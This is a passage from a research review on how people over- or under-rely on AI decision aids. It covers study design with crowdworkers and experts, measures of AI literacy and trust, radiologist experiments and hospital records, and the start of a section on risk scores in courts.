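|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.7 points | +1.7 points |
| High | −0.7 points | +0.3 points |

A radiologist whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average, but whose sense of their own accuracy is one standard deviation below average, would do slightly worse with the AI than without it.

When Martin looked at accuracy alone, its coefficient was only −0.339 (p = 0.052). Accurate radiologists have less room to improve, but they also tend to be well calibrated, which makes them better at judging when to take advice. The coefficients imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the two traits, so their effects partly cancel out unless the analysis includes both accuracy and calibration.

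Both associations therefore have the same direction among crowdworkers guessing ages and radiologists reading X-rays, but they differ in size. One standard deviation of calibration corresponds to a fifth of the average gain among the Prolific participants but almost the whole average gain among the radiologists, because their average gain was so small. Neither study shows that crowdworkers and radiologists follow wrong advice equally often, since both measured gains in accuracy, not overreliance.

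The accuracy result is also more robust than the calibration result. The accuracy coefficient stayed negative in all of Martin's checks. The calibration coefficient stayed positive but lost statistical significance in several, for example when every radiologist had equal weight (p = 0.054). Martin also co-wrote the original study and, unlike Caplin and colleagues, did not preregister the analysis. The coefficients describe which radiologists gained more, so a hospital can't use them to determine whether training in calibration would help.

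### How many experts are worth 300 crowdworkers

A fixed budget pays for far fewer experts than crowdworkers. Suppose a researcher can afford either 27 experts, as many as Dratsch and colleagues had, or 300 crowdworkers, and each participant sees 12 wrong recommendations. That produces 324 responses from experts or 3,600 from crowdworkers. But responses from the same person tend to be alike, because some people follow nearly everything and others very little. The usual correction is

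effective observations = n·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where n is the number of people, m is the number of wrong recommendations each of them sees, and ρ is the correlation between two responses from the same person. If ρ is 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2.

| | 27 experts | 300 crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to wrong advice | 324 | 3,600 |
| Effective observations | 101 | 1,125 |
| Margin of error, overreliance rate near 50% | ±10 points | ±3 points |
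| Margin of error, difference between two designs | ±19 points | ±6 points |

The last row assumes that half of the participants use each design. With 27 experts, even a design that cuts overreliance by 15 points could easily appear to have no effect.

Showing the experts more cases doesn't help much. Doubling the number of wrong recommendations each expert sees to 24 raises the effective number of observations from 101 to 116, while doubling the number of experts raises it to 202. Even with unlimited cases, 27 experts can't provide more than 27/0.2 = 135. More cases also take time. If the aid is wrong 5% of the time, an expert has to read 240 cases to see 12 mistakes, which is one reason researchers use error rates that are much too high.

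Having every expert use both designs helps more. If each expert's general tendency to follow advice stays the same, it cancels out of the comparison, and the margin of error for the difference falls from 19 points to about 10. To limit the kind of carry-over seen in the experiment with the aliens, the researcher can leave a few weeks between sessions and vary the order of the designs.

A large sample of crowdworkers can give a more accurate estimate of an effect on experts than a small sample of experts can. In this example, with half of the participants using each design, the crowdworker study has the lower average squared error as long as the true effects in the two groups differ by less than about 9 points. If they differ by more than that, the 27 experts are the better choice despite the noise. The size of this difference is a guess until someone has studied the experts.

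Adding participants also doesn't make up for having too few cases. Hedman and colleagues had 259 participants but only three photographs with wrong advice, one of which showed a severely deformed eardrum. Three other photographs might have produced quite different results, however many physicians looked at them.

### Which group to choose

Crowdworkers are a good choice when the AI's eventual users are ordinary people, such as shoppers or people choosing insurance. They also suit studies of the direction of an effect, such as whether a larger bonus makes people check the AI's advice more, and comparisons of several designs whose effects may be small. They need a task in which they can recognize the AI's mistakes if they try. Otherwise, the study mostly measures whether they trust the AI, because they have no other basis for rejecting its advice.

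Students are useful for long or closely supervised sessions like Skitka's simulated flights, which would be hard to run online. Students training for the profession being studied can also stand in for its junior members. The medical students in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues were at most two years from working as junior doctors, who routinely prescribe medicines when patients arrive at a hospital. These students are close to the right population for testing an aid that junior doctors will use, though their results may overstate how often a senior doctor would follow a bad alert.

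Professionals are necessary when a hospital wants to know how many of an AI aid's mistakes its doctors will catch, when noticing a mistake takes years of training, or when a design could plausibly help novices but harm experts. It makes sense to recruit them through a department's staff list instead of an open call, record how many decline, and let them use their normal equipment.

Many projects can use two groups in sequence. A researcher might test five designs on crowdworkers, then have 30 radiologists use both the best one and the hospital's current screen. The first stage could eliminate a design that, like the warning in the example above, works only for people who can see the mistakes. If the researcher has good reason to expect a design to help experts in particular, they should test it on the radiologists even if it did nothing for the crowdworkers.

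## Measuring AI literacy, attitudes and cultural background

Radiologists with the same training and experience can differ in what they know about AI, how often they use it and how much they trust it. Researchers measure these traits to find out who overrelies on an AI aid and to check whether their participants resemble its eventual users.

### What counts as AI literacy

AI literacy usually means knowing roughly how AI works and being able to use it, judge its output and recognize ethical problems. Researchers measure it in different ways, often along with experience and trust.

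| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Tested knowledge | A question with a right answer, such as which task suits a chatbot set to give more varied output |
| Self-rated knowledge | Agreeing or disagreeing that one can choose the best AI product for a task |
| Experience | How often a person uses ChatGPT or similar products |
| General trust | Agreeing or disagreeing that AI is more accurate than people |

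People's ratings of their own AI literacy barely correlate with their test scores. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies and found a correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), at which self-ratings account for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. All three studies came from one research program and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so other questionnaires might match test scores more closely. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also found low correlations among 288 Taiwanese teachers, between 0.07 and 0.24 depending on which parts of the two measures were compared.

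*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) points out that measuring overconfidence as self-rating minus test score makes it mechanically related to the test score. If self-ratings and test scores are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the difference correlates at −1/√2, or about −0.71, with the test score. A researcher who finds that "overconfident" people follow more wrong advice may only have found that people with low test scores do. It is safer to enter both scores in the analysis separately.

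### Why these measures can predict opposite things

Knowledge about AI can reduce overreliance by helping people notice an aid's mistakes. It can also teach them that such aids are usually right, which makes them follow more advice, both correct and incorrect. Self-ratings of this knowledge partly reflect confidence, and a confident person may feel able to manage without the aid or able to use it well.

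In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. They attribute this to AI seeming magical to people who don't understand how it can write a poem or judge a joke. The relationship reversed for tasks that didn't seem to require human qualities. However, the researchers measured willingness to use AI, and someone who would rather not use an aid may still accept its answer after seeing it.

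In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), by contrast, people who rated their own AI literacy higher relied more on an AI assistant, even though they trusted its competence less. The 407 participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a flood barrier, then talked to the assistant, which argued against the experts. The scenario deliberately had no correct answer, so the experiment measured reliance but not overreliance.

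These findings don't contradict each other, because the measures, tasks and outcomes all differed. But they show that a claim such as "AI literacy reduces overreliance" is too vague to test.

### An experiment in nine countries

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), covered 9,016 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then got advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser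 as extensively tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn combined three measures into an index of AI background: a two-question quiz, how much people had heard or read about AI, and their experience with AI applications and programming. They expected people with no background to distrust AI, people with a little to overestimate it, and people with a lot to know its limits. The table shows their statistical model's predictions of how often people would change their answer after advice from the AI.

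| | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having heard or read about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Quiz | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

There were only two possible answers and about half of the advice was wrong, so the AI contradicted about half of all first answers, however accurate the participant was. Changing 25% of all answers therefore means switching to the AI's answer in about half of the cases where it disagreed.

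The rise and fall fits the theory, but the fall is less certain than the table suggests because few participants had enough AI background to show how far switching declines. In the model, an index score of x changes the log-odds of switching by 1.289x − 1.547x². Predicted switching peaks at a score of about 0.42 and drops to 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the published summary, the formula gives about 19%. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, where the curve is still rising, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The plain averages also rise and then fall, with a peak near the average score of 0.22, so the formula didn't create the hump.

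These percentages also combine right and wrong advice, so they aren't rates of overreliance. People with the most background might switch less because they catch more of the AI's mistakes or because they reject more of its good advice. One analysis favors the first explanation, because among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one, instead of the reverse, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background increased.

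Skill at the task mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. People who got every practice aircraft wrong later changed over 25% of their answers after the AI's advice, while those with a perfect practice score changed 18% of theirs.

### A trial in which every doctor had AI training

If knowledge about AI protects people from overreliance, training should help. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

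Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). If the entire loss came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among doctors who saw the wrong advice was probably larger.

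The trial shows that trained doctors can be misled, but it couldn't measure the effect of the training because it had no untrained doctors. If untrained doctors would have lost 25 points, the course prevented almost half of the loss. If they would also have lost 14, the course made no difference. If they would have lost only 5, it made matters worse, perhaps by making doctors more confident in their use of ChatGPT. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to the course or to no course, then give half of each group flawed recommendations.

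*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) shows why studies of AI training need a control group. In the study, 141 people learned about AI by playing the part of a language model in training, while 133 people in a control group did something else. Trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 in the trained group, but also from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group. Without the control group, the researchers might have attributed the whole decline to the training. The trained group rated its own AI literacy higher afterward, but people who have just taken a course may rate themselves higher whether or not they learned anything.

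Changes in behavior are more convincing. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared middle-school students who had attended a two-hour workshop with a control group and found that the workshop changed how students used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term.

### Trust in AI and enjoyment of thinking

People also arrive with expectations about machines in general. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), before participants had seen the AI do anything, those who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation expected the AI's accuracy to be about 8 percentage points higher, on average.

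General trust can also moderate a design's effect. In the aircraft experiment, describing the AI as extensively tested made people with above-average trust clearly more likely to switch, but it mattered less to people with below-average trust. A study of mostly trusting participants would therefore overstate such a description's effect on skeptics.

Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking. Questionnaires measure it with statements such as "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much," an item in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). According to *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), several earlier studies found that people with a high need for cognition follow fewer wrong recommendations. This fits the acceptance formula, since checking feels like less effort to someone who enjoys it.

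Need for cognition doesn't seem to predict how often people turn to AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found no significant relationship between the trait and using AI on a task (p = 0.50), while people with a more positive attitude toward AI used it more. People who enjoy thinking might ask for advice as often as anyone else but examine it more closely. A researcher who records only whether participants consult the AI would miss this difference.

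### Separating culture from the use of rating scales

Tully and colleagues also compared data from 27 countries and found that people were more receptive to AI in countries with lower AI literacy. This doesn't show that people in those countries accept more wrong advice.

Part of any gap in ratings between countries may come from how people use the scale. Suppose people in two countries trust AI equally and follow 40% of its wrong recommendations, but people in one country tend to avoid the ends of a seven-point scale. They might rate their trust at 5 on average, while people in the other country average 6.5. The survey would show a large cultural difference even though trust and behavior are the same in both countries.

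Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Horowitz and Kahn limited this problem by using four favorable statements about AI and three unfavorable ones. The unfavorable statements are scored in reverse, so if someone rates every statement one point too high, most of the error cancels and the average is off by only a seventh of a point. Mixing the statements doesn't correct for people who avoid the ends of the scale.

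Unfavorable statements need careful wording. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 12% of 121 participants agreed that they were never alert to privacy and security issues when using AI. Some of them probably overlooked the word "never," since answers to this item had little relation to those for the other seven. Unfavorable statements without a negative word, such as "AI is dangerous," avoid this problem.

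Knowledge tests don't depend on rating scales, but they can be culturally specific too. One question Zhang and colleagues gave the Taiwanese teachers was about tasks related to the video game *Identity V*. The game could confuse a teacher elsewhere who understands chatbots well. Verí cites a review of 16 AI literacy scales published by mid-2024, none of which had been tested to see whether it works the same way across cultures.

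Counting how often people follow wrong advice avoids these problems, but it doesn't isolate the effect of culture. In the aircraft experiment, one polling company recruited the Americans and Russians and another recruited everyone else, and the Chinese and Russian samples included only urban adults. Horowitz and Kahn also adjusted their main analysis for country, so the hump in the table describes differences between people in the same country and is not evidence about differences between cultures.

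Recruiting more people in each country doesn't make up for having few countries. A study of nine countries has only nine data points for relating reliance to a national trait, such as respect for authority. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and differences in wealth, schooling and much else could still explain it.

### Whether older results describe people now

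Horowitz and Kahn collected their data in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Participants in 2026 have seen AI write fluent answers, and many have caught it making things up. That experience could make them more trusting or more suspicious, so there is no obvious way to correct an older estimate.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

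| | Public, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI background index, revised version | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, adjusted | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see the features they needed. The paper also gives lower rates of 9.0% and 3.9%, which appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The cadets resisted wrong advice better by either calculation.

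The two groups differed in date, military training and skill at the task, so the comparison can't show that people in general have become less prone to overreliance. Greater AI background doesn't explain the gap well. On the 2022 curve, raising the AI background index from 0.25 to 0.41 would increase switching by a little under one percentage point, although the researchers have since changed how they calculate the index. In the model that compared cadets with the public, AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

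Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little, because recognizing an aircraft doesn't depend on technology and the average person still knows little about AI. They could test this by repeating the experiment with members of the general public recruited as in 2022. A researcher with a smaller budget can repeat one condition from an older study within a new study, using the original cases, instructions and pay. If the overreliance rate is similar to the original, other results from that period are more likely to hold.

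Questionnaires also become outdated. In 2022, asking whether people had heard about AI from friends or the news helped distinguish between them, but it would hardly distinguish anyone now. Papers should state when the researchers collected the data, since publication can come years later, as with the 2022 survey, which appeared in a journal only in 2024.

### What to measure, and when

A sensible set of measures would be a short knowledge test, a question about how often people use chatbots, a few favorable and unfavorable statements about AI, a short need-for-cognition scale and some practice cases without advice. One suitable knowledge test is the 12-question AICOS-S. Verí reports a median score of 8 among 2,131 German-speaking adults. Self-rated AI literacy is worth adding only if the researcher is interested in confidence itself.

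Participants should answer these questions before they see any advice. Horowitz and Kahn asked about trust after ten rounds in which about half of the advice was wrong. Someone who had caught several mistakes may have reported less trust, so low trust could be a result of rejecting the AI's advice as well as a cause. If participants use different versions of an aid before answering, the version can also affect their answers, which creates the same bias as a late attention check.

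Asking participants before the task whether AI is dangerous may put them on their guard. Asking in a separate survey a few days earlier reduces this risk. Otherwise, the researcher can ask a random half of the participants these questions first and see whether it changes how often they follow wrong advice.

### How many participants an interaction test needs

Testing whether an explanation helps knowledgeable people more than others requires testing an interaction, the difference between two treatment effects. If N participants are split equally between two designs, the variance of the estimated effect is 4σ²/N, where σ is the standard deviation of people's overreliance rates. Splitting each group again into high and low scorers leaves N/4 people in each cell, and the variance of the estimated interaction is 16σ²/N. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four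 times as many people, and an interaction half that size takes 16 times as many.

The table assumes that each participant sees 12 wrong recommendations and follows about half of them, and that two responses from the same person have a correlation of 0.2. That makes σ about 26 percentage points. The numbers in the table give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

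| What the researcher wants to detect | Participants |
|---|---|
| A 10-point difference between two designs | 210 |
| An effect 10 points larger among high scorers than low scorers | 840 |
| The same, using exact scores instead of two halves | 530 |
| The same, allowing for the measurement error of a 12-question test | 750 |
| An effect 5 points larger among high scorers, using two halves | 3,350 |

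The third and fourth rows assume that the effect changes steadily with the score, and the fourth also uses the reliability of 0.71 that Verí reports for AICOS-S. Having everyone use both designs, with six wrong recommendations in each, would cut the 840 to about 210 if using one design doesn't affect how people use the other.

Researchers should also choose the trait in advance, because if they test five unrelated traits that make no difference, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear to change the effect of the design.

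## Checking experiments on radiologists against hospital records

Well-chosen participants and incentives make an experiment more realistic, but only records from real workplaces can show whether people there behave the same way. Radiology allows this comparison because researchers have run a large experiment with professional radiologists, and other researchers have followed a hospital system for several years after it introduced AI.

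### Old X-rays with and without AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment whose data Martin reanalyzed. The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, or with both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. The AI gave a probability for each finding, such as an abnormally white area in the lungs. The radiologists gave their own probabilities on a slider and could recommend treatment or follow-up.

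No definitive test exists for many of these findings, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Yet participants' stated probabilities were off by about 23 percentage points on average, whether or not they saw the AI's predictions. Clinical history reduced this error by about 1 point. Participants did take the AI's predictions into account, since the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18% when they could see them.

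The AI's lead depends on who defines the correct answer. The AI ranks only at the 43rd percentile when the standard is the average opinion of the other participants. This standard probably favors the participants, but AI assistance didn't improve their accuracy by that measure either.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the participants with the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. On the two main findings, both groups disagreed with the expert panel about 19% of the time, so having no patient waiting for a diagnosis doesn't seem to have made the participants careless. But the comparison covers only readings without AI, and radiologists might still treat an AI's advice differently when a real patient is involved.

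### A piece rate and a $120 bonus

The researchers paid the companies $7.50 to $13 per patient, and the companies also paid their radiologists a piece rate. There was no time limit. The Vietnamese radiologists were unpaid and performed about as well.

Some of the paid participants, chosen at random, could also win a $120 gift card, and more accurate probability estimates raised their chance of winning. Agarwal (2022), in *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, registered the comparison between participants with and without this incentive before the experiment began. The researchers set the rule so that 30% of participants in a pilot would win. At that rate, the prize is worth $36 on average, or 60 cents for each of the 60 patient cases that most participants read, which is a small addition to a piece rate of around $10 per patient.

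The bonus had no detectable effect on accuracy or reading time. When participants saw the AI's predictions without a clinical history, those with the bonus moved 5.4 percentage points closer to the AI and those without it moved 3.3 points closer. Greiner and colleagues similarly found that performance pay made people follow an algorithm more in an experiment on Airbnb prices. But the difference among the radiologists was one of several comparisons, and a joint test of the bonus's effects on how closely they followed the AI was not significant (p = 0.17).

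### Two mistakes in using the AI's predictions

To explain why an accurate AI didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues modeled how participants combined its predictions with their own opinions. The model uses odds, the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b · log(AI's evidence) + d · log(own odds)

The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should change the odds. Suppose 15% of X-rays show a finding, so the odds are 0.18. If the AI puts the chance at 60% for one X-ray, the odds rise to 1.5, a factor of about 8.5. Someone who combined the two sources correctly would have b and d both equal to 1.

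Automation neglect means giving the AI's prediction less weight than its accuracy warrants. Agarwal and colleagues define it as b, the weight on the AI's prediction, being smaller than d, the weight on the radiologist's own assessment. They estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. With these weights, a radiologist who put the chance at 30% before seeing the AI's 60% would raise it to about 45%. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, giving both full weight would raise it to 78%.

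The participants' second mistake was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own when it often wasn't. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of a finding at 40%, while the AI puts it at 30% because of the same shadow. The AI's prediction adds no new evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 40%. But 30% is twice the usual rate of 15%, so someone who treats it as separate evidence will take it as another reason to suspect a finding. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises to 47%, even though the AI's was lower than their own.

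Agarwal and colleagues divided the participants' assessments into three groups, according to how treating the AI's evidence as independent would change them.

| Expected change | Share of assessments | Effect of AI on average error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 points |

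The improvement in the first group almost exactly cancels the harm in the other two. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases would be better left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes.

The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than the evidence that the AI didn't improve average accuracy. The researchers did not preregister the model, and the weights depend on taking participants' percentages at face value. When they adjusted the percentages for how often a finding was actually present when participants gave each one, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. On those figures, participants gave the AI and their own opinion nearly equal weight.

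Automation neglect can also occur alongside overreliance. Based on the participants' recommendations, the typical radiologist considered a missed finding about twice as bad as a false alarm, which makes follow-up worthwhile above a probability of about 33%. A radiologist whose estimate moves from 30% to 45% because of the AI therefore changes a "no" into a "yes". If the AI is wrong, this is overreliance, even though the radiologist gave its prediction too little weight. This makes the experiment compatible with the apparently opposite result of Dratsch and colleagues, whose radiologists often followed wrong suggestions.

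### Five years of scans for blood clots

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined how radiologists at a large US hospital system diagnosed pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The study used 117,063 CT scans signed by 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites introduced the AI at different times from August 2019 to July 2022, so only 53,880 of the scans have an AI result, and only 187 of the radiologists worked at a site after it introduced the AI.

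The AI gives a yes-or-no answer. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. Otherwise, it gives the scan a grey mark. Radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the AI mostly acted as a second reader.

Radiologists agreed with 84% of positive AI results and 97% of negative ones. They rejected 30% of positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, and the rate then roughly leveled off. They diagnosed a clot despite a negative result in 2 to 3% of cases throughout.

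Radiologists differed widely in how often they rejected the AI's positive results. The median rejection rate fell from about 20% at the start to zero by the fifth year. The 95th percentile fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to 50% by the fifth. Some of this variation is chance. The AI flags about one scan in ten, so a radiologist who reads 100 scans sees only about ten positive results. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting each one, about 17% of those with ten results would reject none and about 21% would reject at least three. A quarter of the radiologists read fewer than 100 scans, and the median in that group was seven.

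There was no clear link between radiologists' experience and how often they accepted positive results. Those with at least 21 years since medical school accepted 81%, compared with 87% for those with 6 to 10 years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The acceptance rate was an estimated 0.18 percentage points lower with each additional year. Judging by the p-value of 0.24, the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 10 points to an increase of 2 points over 20 years. Experience didn't reliably predict who benefited from the AI in the experiment either, although Martin found that better-calibrated radiologists gained more.

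### Why agreement is not overreliance

Two accurate readers will usually agree even if neither sees the other's results. Suppose 10% of scans show a clot, and the AI and a radiologist each detect 90% of clots and raise a false alarm on 1% of the other scans. If the radiologist never looks at the AI's results, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they will agree with 82% of its positive results and 98% of its negative ones. In the hospital's records, the rates of agreement were 84% and 97%.

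The same calculation casts doubt on Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' suggestion that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones. The radiologist in the example ignores the AI but still produces a similar gap, because clots are rare and a negative result is nearly always right.

To measure overreliance, researchers need to know which AI results were wrong. Published accuracy figures for similar software are no substitute. The paper cites a review in which such systems raised false alarms on 14% of scans without a clot. At that rate, this AI would have raised false alarms on almost 13% of all scans, but it flagged only 10.7% in total.

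Follow-up scans give a little evidence about whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Based on the percentages, radiologists appear to have rejected the AI's positive result for 26 of the patients who returned within 30 days. On the second scan, the AI and the radiologist agreed that 17 of these patients had no clot and 8 had one. The radiologist may have missed those 8 clots the first time, or new ones may have formed. Patients who return also tend to be those whose doctors are still worried. These 26 cases can't be used to study overreliance, because that would require cases in which the radiologist accepted a false alarm.

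Death rates are even harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe them as roughly unchanged, although deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, a larger rise than chance would explain. The AI may not have caused the rise, because the period with AI included the pandemic and a much larger share of emergency scans.

How often people agree with an AI also doesn't show how carefully they check it. The software recorded how often radiologists hovered the cursor over the AI's highlighted image. Radiologists who hovered on about 8% of alerts accepted 81% of positive results, as did those who hovered on about 45%. A group in between accepted 91%. Those who hovered least may have ignored the AI and relied on their own reading, while those who hovered most may have looked closely enough to find reasons to reject its results.

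When researchers know the right answers, they can count the harmful cases directly. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomized trial with pathologists, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those 120, the pathologist adopted the AI's wrong answer in a way that met the trial's strict definition of harm. That is 0.2% of all assisted readings, but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong.

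### Learning or growing deference

The fall in rejections from 30% to 12% could be good or bad. Suppose 10 of every 100 positive results are false alarms. The table shows a hypothetical starting point and two ways of reaching the same rejection rate.

| | False alarms rejected | Correct alarms rejected | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 9 of 10 | 21 of 90 | 10% | 23% |
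| Second year, after learning | 9 of 10 | 3 of 90 | 10% | 3% |
| Second year, after growing deference | 3 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 70% | 10% |

Radiologists may reject fewer of the AI's alarms because they have learned from later test results that it was often right, which is a good reason, or because they have stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations, and add that hospitals may encourage agreement with the AI to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

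Part of the fall may not be due to individual radiologists changing their behavior. The yearly figures are simple averages over sites, so a small site counts as much as a large one. Only three sites had the AI for most of the first year, and three more had joined by the end of 2020. If the original three rejected 18% of positive results in the second year and the new ones rejected 6%, the average would be 12%. The software's interface also improved over time.

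The share of scans with a diagnosed clot is another reason for caution. It would have risen by almost 2 percentage points if radiologists had accepted 18 more of every 100 positive results and changed nothing else. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no discernible change, but the share varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, so they could have missed a rise of that size.

### Comparing the experiment with the records

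The two studies differ in much more than whether the patients were waiting for a diagnosis.

| | Experiment | Hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge many findings on a chest X-ray | Look for one condition on a CT scan with hundreds of images |
| How common the condition was | About 15% for the two main findings | About 10% |
| AI's output | A probability for each finding | An orange alert or a grey mark |
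| Exposure to the AI | One session for most, four for some | Up to five years |
| Correct answer | Average opinion of five experts | Unknown for most scans |

The records support the experiment's finding that radiologists respond to AI in very different ways. In the experiment, 48% of participants became more accurate with the AI. Neither study found that AI saved much time. Participants took about 4% longer per patient when they saw the AI's predictions, and the average time from order to diagnosis at the hospitals rose from 3.6 to 3.7 hours. Much of that time was probably waiting, so the hospital figure is a poor measure of reading speed.

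The experiments and hospital records conflict most clearly on how reliance changes with use. The 33 Vietnamese radiologists completed four sessions at least two weeks apart, and the AI's influence on their probabilities did not change detectably. At the hospitals, the share of positive results that radiologists rejected started at about 30% and fell by more than half. Extrapolating from the four sessions would have missed this drop. But four sessions give people little opportunity to learn how far they can trust an AI, especially if nobody tells them which predictions were right.

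The radiologists could agree with 84% of the AI's positive results and still show automation neglect. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight can still agree with it if the clot is obvious or if a small change in probability is enough to change the diagnosis. Testing for automation neglect would require each radiologist's opinion from before they saw the AI's result, which the hospital didn't record. The records also can't be used to test whether uncertain predictions do harm, because this AI gave only yes-or-no answers.

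### A study that could separate learning from deference

An easy first step would be to run the AI on the 54,150 scans from before its introduction. Those radiologists never saw its results, so the rate at which their diagnoses agreed with it would provide a baseline. If they agreed with 83% of its positive results, the later 84% would be little evidence of the AI's influence. If the baseline were only 65%, radiologists probably changed some of their diagnoses because of the AI.

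A trial is needed to tell whether those changes were good or bad. Wang and Baiocchi propose one in which some decision-makers always have the aid, some never do, and others receive or lose it at different dates. Comparing first-time users with people who have never had the aid gives its immediate effect. Comparing long-term users with first-time users gives the habituation effect. The two effects add up to the aid's total effect at that date. For example, if an AI raises accuracy by 5 points at first but habituation then lowers it by 7, radiologists end up 2 points worse off than without the AI. Testing people who have just lost the aid shows whether using it has weakened or improved their own skills.

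In a hospital, the AI would process every scan, but radiologists working without it wouldn't see its results. A second radiologist could check the hidden alarms soon after each diagnosis, so that those radiologists' patients still benefit from the AI. Experts who didn't know the AI's result or the original diagnosis would then review every case where the two disagreed and a random sample of those where they agreed. Reviewing agreements is essential because a false alarm that a radiologist accepts looks just like a correct diagnosis in the records.

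Such a trial would have to be large. If a tenth of positive results are false alarms, a radiologist could wrongly accept one in only about one scan in 100. Detecting a rise in overreliance from 30% among first-time users to 50% among long-term users would take about 90 false alarms in each group, or roughly 17,000 scans in total. This hospital system performed that many in about a year, but only some of its radiologists would belong to either group at any time, so the trial would need several years or several hospitals.

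Researchers could also run a one-hour experiment with the same radiologists before the hospital introduces the AI and again one and two years afterward, using the hospital's own software and old scans with known diagnoses. They could then check whether radiologists who accept false alarms in the experiment also accept them at work.

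## Checking experiments on risk scores against courts and child protection

Judges and child protection workers have to predict what people will do in the coming months or years, whereas a radiologist's diagnosis is already right or wrong on the day of the scan. Many of them use a risk score, a computed estimate of how likely a bad outcome is. Researchers have tested risk scores with crowdworkers, at a child abuse hotline and in criminal courts.

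### Crowdworkers who judged defendants

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 workers on Mechanical Turk how likely each of 25 defendants was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. The defendants were real people whom judges had released, so the researchers knew the outcomes. Participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy, measured with a version of the Brier score. Some also saw a risk score from a model about as accurate as those used in American courts.

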